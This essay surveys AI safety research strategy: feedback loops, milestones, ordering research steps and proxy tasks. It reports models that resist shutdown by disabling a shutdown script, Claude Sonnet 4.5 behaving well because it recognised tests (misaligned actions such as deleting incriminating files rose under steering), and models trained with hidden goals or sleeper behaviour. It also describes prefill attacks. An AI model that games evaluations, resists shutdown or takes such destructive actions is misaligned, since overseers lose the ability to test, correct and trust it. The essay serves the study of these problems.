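# Feedback Loops and Milestones in AI Safety Research Strategy

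## What counts as feedback and as a milestone

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against their developers' intentions. Some of this research deals with products already in use, and some prepares for systems that do not exist yet, above all artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Researchers who prepare for such systems have to choose projects, and decide when to abandon them, with no direct way to check whether the work will help. Much of their debate about strategy concerns two partial remedies, feedback loops and milestones. Feedback loops let researchers correct their course as they work, and milestones let them judge whether they have made progress.

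In *AI safety seems hard to measure*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky wishes that safety researchers could test an AI system, try another way of developing it if the test goes badly, and take a good result as a sign that things are probably fine. He thinks car safety research mostly works this way.

AI safety research departs from that form partly because the systems it aims to make safe don't exist yet. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) opens by noting that AI development will already have transformed any world in which AI poses a catastrophic risk. The company's researchers often meet colleagues who want to reduce that risk but can't tell which of today's work will be useful to developers then.

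Waiting for the systems to arrive would not remove the difficulty, because some failures allow no second attempt. Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, divides the situations an AI might meet into safe inputs and dangerous inputs. On a dangerous input, the AI has a real chance of escaping human control if it tries. Developers need it not to try, but they can train and test it only on safe inputs, since a failed test on a dangerous one could be the catastrophe itself. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". He does not think the problem is hopeless in itself. A person can be quite sure that a close friend would not commit murder, though the friend has never had a good opportunity, and engineers got the Moon landing right on the first try that counted. It is harder with AI because developers may misjudge behaviour even on safe inputs, the AI may be working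 to deceive them, and they understand little of what goes on inside it. There are also fewer safe inputs as systems improve. An AI that is good enough at hacking, for instance, might be dangerous to run at all on most available computer systems.

So the evidence that researchers can gather is indirect, and its quality varies a great deal.

### Delay, noise and relevance

A feedback loop is a cycle of trying something, observing the result and revising. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) describes the version familiar from most technical fields, in which people try a design, see what goes wrong and repeat until it works. How much a researcher learns from a loop depends on its delay (the time between the attempt and the observation), its noise (how far results vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of the attempt) and its relevance (how closely the result tracks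 what the researcher ultimately cares about).

Leaded petrol is Wentworth's example of delay. Lead made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory trial would have exposed the harm to people who breathed the exhaust. A test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal that harm, and the widespread use of leaded petrol was in effect such a test.

Noisy feedback is less of a problem than irrelevant feedback, because repeated testing reduces noise. Suppose that each test of a method returns the method's true value, plus a fixed error *b*, plus a random error that averages to zero. Averaging over *n* independent tests shrinks the typical random error by a factor of √*n*, so four times as many tests halve it, but *b* stays the same. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in discussing how people will judge the work of very capable AI. Experts will disagree about hard problems,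 which makes their verdicts noisy. Systematic mistakes are worse, because a capable model can learn to exploit them, much as a student with a less intelligent teacher might learn to write answers that the student knows are wrong but that earn high marks.

A feedback loop can therefore be fast and low-noise but still useless. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The number falls, perhaps partly because of real repairs, but the easiest way to earn the money is to write programs that fail silently, and over time the customers are probably worse off. The executive gets prompt, precise error counts that no longer show how well the software works. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for it.

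### The vocabulary of intermediate goals

A milestone is an intermediate result that researchers state in advance, that someone can check, and that would count as progress toward the final goal. "Understand deception in language models better" is not a milestone, because nobody could tell when it had been achieved. A higher score on a standard test is easy to state and check, but it may not be a milestone, because it may not bring researchers closer to the final goal. Stating the result in advance keeps researchers from redefining success to fit whatever they found.

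Research is grounded when researchers regularly test its claims against something outside their own concepts. The term has a particular history in interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behaviour, often from its internal computations. One of the field's best-known tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, ideally ones that a person can understand. Researchers can score an SAE by its reconstruction error, the difference between the rewritten activity and the original. This is an internal metric because it measures only how well the SAE performs its own task, and it can improve without enabling anyone to do anything new with the SAE. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the interpretability team he leads at Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda recalls working to improve such scores through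 the first half of 2024 and doubts that he learned much from it.

A steering vector is a cruder tool. It is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They can make one by recording the activity that two contrasting prompts produce, such as one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracting one recording from the other.

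That pair of prompts matters because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team's main statement of its approach, opens with a case from Anthropic. Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend, unexpectedly found a misalignment rate of 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at spotting tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The tests had been giving quick, clean feedback that at first looked like very good news but was irrelevant.

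When no existing model shows a flaw clearly enough to study, researchers can deliberately train a model to have that flaw. They use this model, called a model organism, to test methods for finding or fixing the flaw. In one such exercise, a team gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to work out what it was without being told. Model organisms have an advantage over naturally occurring flaws because someone already knows the right answer.

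Three more terms connect experiments like these to the distant goal of reducing risk from AI. The first, a theory of change, is the chain of steps by which research is supposed to reduce that risk. A companion essay from Google DeepMind gives an example in which a model is caught planting a security vulnerability in important monitoring code. Its developers should respond very differently if the model was scheming than if it was confused, so better methods of explaining behaviour would help them respond in proportion. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, gives a theory of change for the DeepMind approach in which researchers quickly develop tools with measurable effects on present safety problems. This version leaves out the step that people dispute, from usefulness on present models to lower risk from later ones.

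The DeepMind team uses "North Star" to mean the real intermediate goal that a project serves, usually one about future systems. A proxy task is an objective task that researchers can attempt today and that should track progress toward the North Star. In the Sonnet case, the theory of change is that developers need to find out how well aligned future models are. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently under test, and the proxy task is to try to suppress a present-day behaviour that depends on evaluation awareness.

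A North Star concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers can't test their progress on it directly and need a proxy task to create a feedback loop. Success on a proxy task, at a level the researchers set beforehand, is one kind of milestone. The team also lets researchers explore first and look for a proxy task afterwards. A task found that way can confirm that a discovery is real, but it doesn't count as a milestone because nobody had committed to it in advance.

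### From theory to experiments on real models

For much of its history the field had few suitable systems to experiment on, and its most prominent early work was largely argument and mathematics. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, recalls in a comment under Google DeepMind's essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Paul Christiano and a few others sought fundamental scientific progress in understanding intelligence, and that several of them no longer believe it feasible. Interpretability was experimental much earlier, though its aims were distant. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023) described his group's research as an attempt to lay a foundation, chiefly by solving superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Newer models then began to show behaviour that researchers had theorised about for years. According to the DeepMind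 team, there were only minor signs of evaluation awareness before 2025; by the end of that year it was interfering with tests of a commercial model. Techniques for building model organisms also improved. Anthropic's 2025 list of research directions consists largely of work that people can do on existing models, such as monitoring their internal activity or trying to break their safeguards, and Google DeepMind announced an applied interpretability team whose aim was to make models safer in production. The DeepMind interpretability team itself gave up the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal.

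### Three claims about how research advances

In explaining that decision, Google DeepMind's team makes three claims that apply well beyond interpretability. The team holds that long-term progress generally breaks down into shorter stepping stones, and that research with feedback loops progresses faster per unit of effort than research without them. It is also sceptical of ungrounded long-term bets, writing that basic science without clear milestones "feels like fumbling in the dark".

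The team presents these claims as beliefs, in a passage that sets out which of its premises a reader might reject, and it reports no measurement of the rate of progress with and without feedback. It thinks AGI is likely enough to arrive within two to five years that it favours work that would produce results in that time. But it believes tighter feedback loops would matter even if AGI were 20 years away, so its argument for feedback does not depend on short timelines.

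Almost any finished discovery can be retold as a series of steps, so the claim about stepping stones is useful in practice only if researchers can identify the steps before they take them. The claim about speed is hard to test because problems that give quick feedback may simply be easier, in which case they would advance faster whatever method people used. The team's experience with SAEs partly avoids this problem, since the same group studied the same tool first with internal metrics and then with outside tasks, and Nanda found the second approach far more productive. But this is one team's judgement in hindsight, and the later work benefited from the earlier work.

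Researchers can be sceptical of ungrounded bets without being sceptical of long ones. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, still wants to understand neural networks completely, and in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) he agrees that good empirical feedback is essential to a healthy field. He argues that his programme has it. Researchers can propose that a small part of a network, a circuit, explains some behaviour, then disable everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. The DeepMind team would rather judge such work by what it achieves on outside tasks. Both sides want a feedback loop but disagree about which results are relevant. The team's practical advice is also milder than its language about fumbling suggests. It wants more researchers to move toward grounded work but does not ask the others to stop.

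Two objections are more fundamental. Ngo argues that the most important breakthroughs cannot be planned, because it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for them in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the AI people can safely test operates under different conditions from the AI that has to be safe already, so feedback from today's models may not apply to the dangerous case at all. They make this argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

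## Breaking a long research goal into steps

Researchers who want to make a future AI system safe have to turn that goal into something they can work on this week. They can work backward from the goal, or backchain, by asking what it requires, then what each requirement needs, until they reach tasks that someone could begin. They can also work forward, or forward-chain, by starting with what people can test now and following up promising results.

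### Backward and forward planning

*Have an unreasonably specific story about the future*, a forum post in favour of backchaining, applies the method to a job testing models for biological risk on an AI company's evaluations team. The goal is to lower the odds that humanity wipes itself out with superintelligent AI. One way is to keep companies from building an unsafe system, which requires a company to decide, at some critical moment, to slow down or hold a model back. Companies are more likely to listen to their own evaluators than to outsiders, which is a reason to work inside one. For the job to help, biological risk must also be serious enough to change the company's decision, and the particular test must reveal something about that risk.

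Writing out the chain shows that its weakest link is the assumption that the company would act on a bad result. Anyone who doubts this should see far less value in the job, however good the tests are. The story is "unreasonably" specific because each added detail makes it less likely to come true. If five links each hold independently with probability 0.8, all five hold only about a third of the time. The author uses the story only to check that at least one route leads from the work to the goal, not as a forecast. The check can't show that the route is the best one, and the author admits that talking to friends about extinction risk also passes it.

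Orthogonal, a research organisation that works on the theory of agents, puts backchaining at the core of its strategy. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* explains that this is meant to avoid long periods of confusion over the wrong questions, such as what GPT-4 wants.

Researchers can also work back from an outcome they fear. *The "Backchaining to Local Search" Technique in AI Alignment* (adamShimi, 2020) describes taking a proposed problem and working out mechanistically how it could arise under local search, the family of training methods that includes gradient descent. This turns a worry about future AI into a claim about a kind of training that people already use. Working back from a catastrophe is also attractive because blocking any one step in the story prevents that version of it, whereas a plan for success needs every step to work. But there may be other routes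 to the same catastrophe.

In *How I select alignment research projects*, an interview about his work at Anthropic, Ethan Perez describes using both directions. When he became curious about evaluation awareness, he tried some questions on the models instead of first reading for half a day, and saw an interesting result. In such cases he usually writes up about a day's experiments and asks colleagues whether to continue. He loses little time on a mistaken line of research when each cycle takes a day or less. He finds this approach most productive just after a new model or capability appears, when nobody has yet tried the easy experiments.

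Perez works backward from a goal when there is a deadline. He chose to study resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) because he expected jailbroken models to do serious harm before long, but he picked which defence to pursue based on early results. He also warns junior researchers against working purely forward without a mentor. Experiments cannot settle every choice. Before his team built its "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that safety training failed to remove, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about what kind of model organism would be worth demonstrating.

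Safety researchers disagree about whether their field relies too much on planning backward from a goal or on working forward from current research. Some think it reasons backward from desired end states too often and should instead look for investigations that give useful feedback. They think most machine learning researchers make the opposite mistake. Ngo argues that the most important breakthroughs cannot be planned. Electricity is an example, since nobody could have listed its uses before understanding it.

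John Wentworth makes the opposite complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He opens with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth had hoped that the field would settle on shared foundations and then advance much faster, but he calls that hope basically dead. In a 2022 review of research proposals, Soares argues that they neglect one of the hardest parts of the problem. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will generalise much better than its alignment, and that many alignment properties that had held until then will break. Working forward depends on feedback from today's models, and this prediction gives a specific reason for his and Yudkowsky's doubt about that feedback.

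Part of this dispute is about whether the field lacks ideas or lacks people to carry them out. If the existing research agendas are promising but understaffed, a researcher can add a great deal by picking one and running experiments quickly, but working faster won't help if none of the agendas would succeed even when complete.

Some researchers take positions in between. *The shortest path between Scylla and Charybdis* recommends the most concrete project that would still be enough to solve the whole alignment problem. Its author admits that people with other views of AI would judge his project, a theory of embedded world-models, either too slow to matter or too simple to work. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, one participant argues that research doesn't need a careful backchained theory of change, but should have either empirical grounding,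 most easily by becoming more useful at some task over time, or a clear argument that it will eventually be useful. This lower standard seems easier to apply, since few people could say with confidence what would be enough to solve alignment.

### Which step to take first

A plan made in either direction usually contains several parts that all have to work. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Jacob Steinhardt (2018) recommends doing first whatever gives the most information per unit of time, which mostly means finding out as early as possible whether the project will fail. He used to start with the easiest parts, and often finished them before meeting an obstacle in the hard part that forced him to scrap the plan. For example, he might spend a while giving an algorithm the statistical properties he wanted, then find it too inflexible for realistic use.

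In a simple case, this advice becomes an exact rule. Suppose that every step must succeed, that the steps succeed or fail independently, and that the researcher stops at the first failure. Each step takes effort *c*, all of it spent before the result is known, and succeeds with probability *p*. The researcher then minimizes expected total effort by doing the steps in order of (1 − *p*)/*c*, highest first. This ratio is the chance of exposing a failure per unit of effort.

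To prove it, take two neighbouring steps with costs *c*₁ and *c*₂ and success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. Swapping them does not affect the steps before them. It does not affect the steps after them either, because the researcher goes on only if both succeed, which has the same probability in either order. So only the expected cost of the pair can change. Doing step 1 first costs *c*₁ + *p*₁*c*₂, since the researcher pays for step 2 only if step 1 succeeds. Doing step 2 first costs *c*₂ + *p*₂*c*₁. Step 1 should therefore go first when

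*c*₁ + *p*₁*c*₂ < *c*₂ + *p*₂*c*₁,

which rearranges to

(1 − *p*₁)/*c*₁ > (1 − *p*₂)/*c*₂.

Any order that isn't sorted by this ratio has two neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them lowers the expected cost. Repeating these swaps eventually sorts the whole list, so no order has a lower expected cost than the sorted one.

Suppose step A takes 4 weeks and succeeds with probability 0.9, B takes 2 weeks with probability 0.5, and C takes 6 weeks with probability 0.6. The chance that all three succeed is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27 in any order. The ratio of failure probability to weeks is 0.25 for B, 0.067 for C and 0.025 for A, so the rule puts the steps in the order B, C, A. The researcher spends 2 weeks on B, reaches C with probability 0.5 and reaches A with probability 0.3, so the expected time is 2 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2 weeks. For someone who attempts many such projects, dividing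 by 0.27 gives an expected 23 weeks or so per success.

| Order | Expected weeks | Expected weeks per success |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 6.2 | 23.0 |
| B, A, C | 6.7 | 24.8 |
| C, B, A | 8.4 | 31.1 |
| A, B, C | 8.5 | 31.5 |
| C, A, B | 9.48 | 35.1 |
| A, C, B | 10.48 | 38.8 |
| All 12 weeks committed in advance | 12 | 44.4 |

The worst order starts with the surest step and ends with the riskiest, which is close to the habit Steinhardt gave up. Most of the benefit here comes from choosing the right first step, because the two orders that begin with B differ by only half a week.

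Which task to do first can depend on when failures become apparent. Steinhardt compares an easy task that takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time with a hard one that takes 4 hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If he learns the outcome only at the end of a task, he should do the easy one first. He also considers a model in which the chance of failure appearing is constant throughout a task. He then ranks tasks by −ln(*p*)/*c*, where *p* is the probability of success and *c* is the time required. The hard task narrowly comes first, because a task that will probably fail tends to fail early. He expects both models to be somewhat wrong and treats his probabilities as rough categories.

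He expects larger gains from what he calls de-risking, which means finding a quick way to learn whether a step is feasible before carrying it out. Someone who plans to build a large dataset and train a model on it can first download a few thousand examples and inspect them. In the three-step example, suppose a half-week pilot could reliably show whether C will work. Although the pilot adds half a week to any project that succeeds, the best plan would then be to run it first, followed by B, A and C, for an expected time of 4.52 weeks. For a system with several parts, a researcher can also replace one part with a version that has an unfair advantage, such as access to the answers, to see how well the whole system could possibly perform. If even that performance is not good enough, there is no point in building the real part.

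There is little evidence on how much this helps in practice. Steinhardt says that he made little progress for over a year before adopting the approach and then finished a project every four months on average, but he also made other changes, and this is only one person's experience. He estimates that sorting tasks by failure rate alone improves efficiency two- or threefold. In the example above, the best order is better than the worst by a factor of 1.7.

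### The value of being able to stop

Being able to stop early can also decide whether a project is worth starting. Suppose success in the three-step project would be worth 30 weeks of the researcher's time. With a 0.27 chance of success, the project is worth 8.1 weeks on average. That is less than the 12 weeks the researcher would spend if they had to commit to all three steps in advance, but more than the 6.2 weeks they would expect to spend if they could quit at the first failure.

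In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, a paper on US government support for liquid fuels made from coal, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin criticise a "Manhattan Project mentality" that treats research funding as all or nothing. Their simplest example is a project with two stages that pays a reward only after both. Suppose the stages cost $1 million and $4 million and the expected reward is $3 million. A funder who commits to both stages at the start will lose $2 million on average. But suppose the first stage will show, with equal probability, that the reward should be either $9 million or minus $3 million (a new technology can turn out worse than what it replaces). A funder who stops on bad news pays $1 million for an even chance of a $5 million profit from the second stage, and so gains $1.5 million on average. Half the time the first million will look wasted, but Weitzman and colleagues don't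 see it that way, because the option of stopping made the project worth starting.

The general theory comes from Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*. In their main model a funder pays as the work proceeds, receives the benefit only at the end and can stop at any moment. Let *C* be the expected cost of finishing, *μ* the current estimate of the benefit and *σ* the standard deviation of that estimate, and assume that *σ* shrinks in proportion to *C* as the work goes on. The funder should continue when

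*C* ≤ E[*Y* | *Y* ≥ *μ*],

where *Y* is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. The right-hand side is the average of *Y* over only those values that are at least *μ*. It rises with both *μ* and *σ*, so a more uncertain project can justify a lower expected benefit. With almost no uncertainty, the rule reduces to the ordinary test that the benefit should exceed the cost. But if finishing costs $10 million and *σ* is $20 million, it pays to continue as long as the expected benefit is above about minus $10.4 million. The cutoff falls below zero whenever *σ* is more than about 1.25 times *C*. Nobody would ever collect a negative benefit, since the funder would stop first.

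Uncertainty makes the option to stop more valuable only if the work itself will resolve it, so a project is not worth starting just because it is speculative. Roberts and Weitzman show that uncertainty which research cannot reduce has no effect on the decision. An AI safety researcher, for example, may be very unsure whether a method will work on systems far more capable than today's. If nothing in the project can settle that before those systems exist, the doubt adds nothing to the value of being able to stop. The theory also assumes honest estimates. Optimists who expect every project to look better after one more stage will keep paying for bad ones.

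The main model assumes a fixed order of stages. When researchers can choose the order, Roberts and Weitzman recommend starting with the stages that give the most information per unit of expected cost. This is Steinhardt's principle, except that Roberts and Weitzman measure information by how much a stage reduces uncertainty about the project's benefit. Wind-tunnel tests on small models of a new aircraft are a good early stage because they remove much of the uncertainty for little of the total cost. Weitzman and colleagues suspect that three or four chances to stop a project are about as good as an unlimited number, so funders probably don't need to review it constantly.

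### Where the ordering rule fails

The ratio (1 − *p*)/*c* gives the best order only under the conditions of the proof, which research often doesn't meet. For example, some steps have prerequisites. If B cannot begin until A is complete, the order B, C, A is impossible, and the best remaining order is A, B, C, with an expected time of 8.5 weeks. A now goes first despite having the lowest ratio, because B, the riskiest step, depends on it. A researcher can treat such a pair as one step. Here the combined step has an expected time of 5.8 weeks and a success probability of 0.45, so its ratio is 0.095, which puts it ahead of C. Short pilots also help, since they can test part of a later step before its prerequisite is finished.

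Risks may also be correlated. Suppose B and C share an assumption, and C is certain to succeed if B does. The chance of overall success rises from 0.27 to 0.45. C should now go last, because running it after B succeeds provides no new information. The order B, A, C takes 6.7 weeks on average, compared with 7 for B, C, A. Correlation is more troubling when no early step tests the shared assumption. The breakdown that Soares expects would be a risk of this kind, because it could make many safety methods fail at once after each had passed its own tests.

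The rule also treats a failed step as the end of the project, but a researcher can often try the step another way. Steinhardt imagines a plan with three steps and ten ways to attempt each. If he can solve the steps separately, he has at most 30 things to try. If they depend on one another, there are 1,000 combinations, and one failure rules out only 0.1% of them. He therefore asks why an attempt failed, hoping to find a reason that rules out a whole approach. He once spent months on several approaches before realising they all failed for the same reason, though he'd had the data to see it within a couple of weeks.

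When any one of several approaches would be enough, the researcher should look for an early success. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves the general problem of searching among uncertain alternatives with different costs and rewards. If each success is worth the same, the swapping argument now ranks the approaches by *p*/*c*, highest first. If A, B and C were alternative solutions to one problem, the best order would be B, A, C. A moves up from last place because it is likely to work.

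Partial results can be valuable on their own. Suppose A would produce a tool worth 4 weeks of work even if the rest of the project failed. After subtracting the tool's expected value, the net work is 4.9 weeks for the order B, A, C and 5.12 weeks for B, C, A, so the rule no longer picks the best order. Roberts and Weitzman consider a related case in which the funder can take the benefit at any time and further research only improves the estimate of its size. The funder should abandon the project if the estimate falls low enough, take the benefit if the estimate rises high enough, and pay for more research in between.

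Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a partial result is worth anything. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one side doubts the value of explaining, say, 90% of a language model's performance. By a rough estimate given there, an explanation of GPT-4 that captured less than about 98% would perform only as well as GPT-3.5, and so might leave out whatever made the stronger model dangerous. The other side thinks it could be useful to explain only an important part of what a model does. If the sceptics are right, almost all the benefit comes at the end, as in Roberts and Weitzman's main model.

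The most serious difficulty arises when nobody can name the steps. *Value generalisation theory of change* claims that alignment does not divide into simpler problems, at least until researchers solve generalisation, roughly how an AI extends what it has learned about values to new situations. If so, researchers could reach every milestone on a published list and still not have an aligned system. Some steps may also be impossible to recognise in advance. Steinhardt argues that ruling out bad ideas quickly leaves more time for long shots. But his method compares only options someone has already thought of, so it can favour work that is easy to describe over work that matters more.

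## Testing progress on proxy tasks

Researchers who have listed the steps of a plan still need evidence that completing them brings the goal closer. When the goal concerns future AI systems, they have to get that evidence from current systems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has described a procedure for doing this, based largely on what the team thinks went wrong in its own earlier research.

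### From theory of change to proxy task

In a focused project, researchers first choose a theory of change, then a North Star, and then a proxy task. The theory of change usually stays the same throughout the project, but the North Star and the proxy task can both change as the researchers learn how well the proxy tracks the North Star.

One theory of change, such as catching an AI that is scheming against its developers, can lead to several North Stars. One would be to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems, and a matching proxy task is to extract a known goal from a model organism. Another would be to detect deception in future systems, for which the team suggests trying to detect lies that present models tell without prompting, for instance when someone asks a model whether it faked its tests. Researchers would first have to collect such cases and establish that they are something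 like deception, and the team thinks it would be reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until better examples turn up. The team would also wait before studying models that reason in vectors instead of words. Detecting deception in them would be extremely important, but nobody knows enough about what they will look like to build a useful task.

The team judges a candidate task by asking whether success on it would make the researchers believe they had made progress on the North Star. Bayes' rule gives this question a more exact form. Suppose a researcher thinks a method has a 20% chance of working on future models. Methods that would work there pass the proxy task 90% of the time, but methods that wouldn't work also pass it 60% of the time. After a pass, the method's chance of working is

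(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27,

which is barely higher than before. If the useless methods passed only 10% of the time, a pass would raise the chance to 69%. A failure is informative either way, since it lowers the chance to about 6% on the easier task and 3% on the harder one. So an undemanding proxy task can rule a method out even though passing it proves little.

Training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints from which a capable model could tell that it is in training. In a project that the DeepMind team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang's North Star was to control what a model learns from such data. Their proxy task was to stop a model from learning a cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. This was demanding because no method could succeed by learning from exceptions. After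 trying several methods and datasets that failed, they found that they could remove the parts of the model's internal activity that corresponded to the unwanted concepts.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

The team's main example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The misalignment rates, 0% before steering and about 8% after, match Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, but the details make the example less clear-cut.

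The figures come from a set of 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The scenarios closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, and more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

Anthropic's researchers then chose 14 directions in the model's internal activity that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four came from contrasting pairs of prompts. Steering the model away from any of these directions as it worked through the scenarios made it mention tests less often. Steering away from the most effective one also led to misaligned actions 8–9% of the time, but for most directions the rate was 1–5% or zero.

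The 8% is the highest of 14 results on one set of scenarios, and picking the highest of several results tends to overstate the true rate. If the 100 prompts were a random sample of such scenarios, eight failures would be consistent with a true rate between about 3.5% and 15%. The effect was also weaker elsewhere.

| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered |
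|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Google DeepMind concludes that the original tests were measuring evaluation awareness and not alignment. Anthropic concludes only that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. Even with its evaluation awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without any steering. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the invented temptations and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Steering also had a larger effect on a version of Sonnet 4.5 from earlier in training, which Anthropic takes as a sign that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to spotting tests.

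It is also uncertain why steering changed the model's behaviour. To check whether any strong disturbance makes a model misbehave, Anthropic's researchers steered along ten random SAE features with the same strength as the other SAE features, and saw no misaligned actions. But the chosen directions might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, so that removing one would remove some of the other. In that case, the steering itself would have caused the misbehaviour, and Sonnet 4.5 might never misbehave in real use. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened. Anthropic considers it less likely because the contrasting prompts never refer to good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without first reasoning aloud, as normally happens before such an act.

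Anthropic also looked for a link between evaluation awareness and misbehaviour without steering the model. Its researchers ran the earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 prompts and excluded the responses that mentioned a test. In the remaining responses, the activity of four features linked to evaluation awareness predicted misbehaviour weakly, but better than chance. Those features probably influence the model's ordinary behaviour, but they explain little of the variation.

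By the team's own criterion, the audit is a good proxy for whether researchers can suppress a future model's talk of being in a test, but a weaker one for whether the behaviour they then see matches what the model would do in real use. All 14 steering directions reduced such talk but only some changed the model's actions, so a reduction in talk doesn't show which result to believe. Researchers also can't just pick the direction that produces the most misalignment, since that would build the answer into the measurement. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the steering, recommends optimising only for the suppression of evaluation awareness and measuring the misalignment rate without optimising for it.

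Model organisms could help, because researchers can find out in advance how they behave when they don't suspect a test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training several that act differently under evaluation. Commercial models are also showing more signs of recognising tests. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. Anthropic had so far found only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

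### An audit with a known answer

The model organism with a hidden goal, mentioned earlier, comes from a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, who instilled the goal by fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples). The investigators who had to find the goal succeeded, and Google DeepMind counts this among the successes of SAEs. It also cites the experiment in response to the worry that proxy tasks are too narrow for a field that wants to understand models, since the task was to work out what was going on inside a model.

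The investigators had access to a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents had been used to instil the goal, and those documents were obviously suspicious. Some of the solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated search for odd text. A real model might acquire a bad goal without any such documents, and the team finds it highly unclear that these solutions would work in that case. In the terms of the earlier calculation, a method could pass for the wrong reason. Future versions of the experiment could rule out this kind of search by withholding the documents.

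A proxy task for understanding can be as small as a single prediction that might turn out false. For example, some of the team's researchers claimed that one direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply with such requests, and anyone can check whether it does.

### Simple methods first

When the team investigated why models sometimes resist shutdown, it needed simpler tools than it had expected. In the test, a model solves a series of maths problems on a computer and learns partway through that asking for the next problem will trigger a shutdown. The model can also find and disable the script that performs the shutdown. Models sometimes disabled it, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The ultimate goal was to be able to tell whether behaviour that looks misaligned really is.

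Methods that examine internal activity were expensive to run on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The model seemed confused because it had been told to finish the maths problems and also to accept shutdown. It couldn't do both, and it sometimes put the maths first. To test this explanation, the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority. Gemini then complied every time, and the researchers did not investigate further.

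The explanation doesn't cover every model. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind team can't examine those models, but it speculates that training on coding tasks makes them treat the shutdown script as another problem to solve.

The team concludes from cases like this one that researchers should try every simple method that might work, such as prompting, steering or reading the chain of thought, and develop something new only after these fail. Simple methods provide more information per hour. More complicated methods have more settings to tune and more places for bugs, and developers are less likely to use them on a commercial product. Baselines matter most when a project's contribution is a new method, because success on a task that prompting could also have solved doesn't show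 that the method adds anything. The team admits to a bias toward intellectually satisfying techniques, and it no longer believes that studying a model's internals is inherently more rigorous than studying what the model writes.

A simple method that works best on today's models may not work best on later ones. In a prefill attack, researchers write the opening words of a model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. The team found this to be the best way to extract secret knowledge. A commenter under the team's essay argues that it works because current models do not try to detect it, and that more capable models will. He suggests training model organisms to recognise prefill attacks and then comparing methods on those. That task would be more artificial, but he expects it to be a better guide to future systems.

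Researchers also need to avoid judging a method in its own terms. For example, they might report that an SAE feature has causal effects and seems, from the texts that activate it, to represent evaluation awareness. The team considers this weaker evidence than finding that a vector made from prompts about evaluation makes a model blackmail people more often. The first claim depends on the SAE having divided the model's activity meaningfully and on someone having interpreted the feature correctly, whereas people can observe blackmail without knowing anything about SAEs.

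SAE findings can meet this standard. While studying why models invent facts, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando found features that seemed to be active only when a model knew something about a person or thing, and others that seemed to be active only when it didn't. Steering with these features could make a model invent answers about things it didn't know, or claim ignorance in reply to easy questions. Many trivial interventions can disrupt a model's "I don't know", but Obeso and Ferrando had searched for the features without reference to refusing or answering, so the effect was unlikely to be an artefact of the search.

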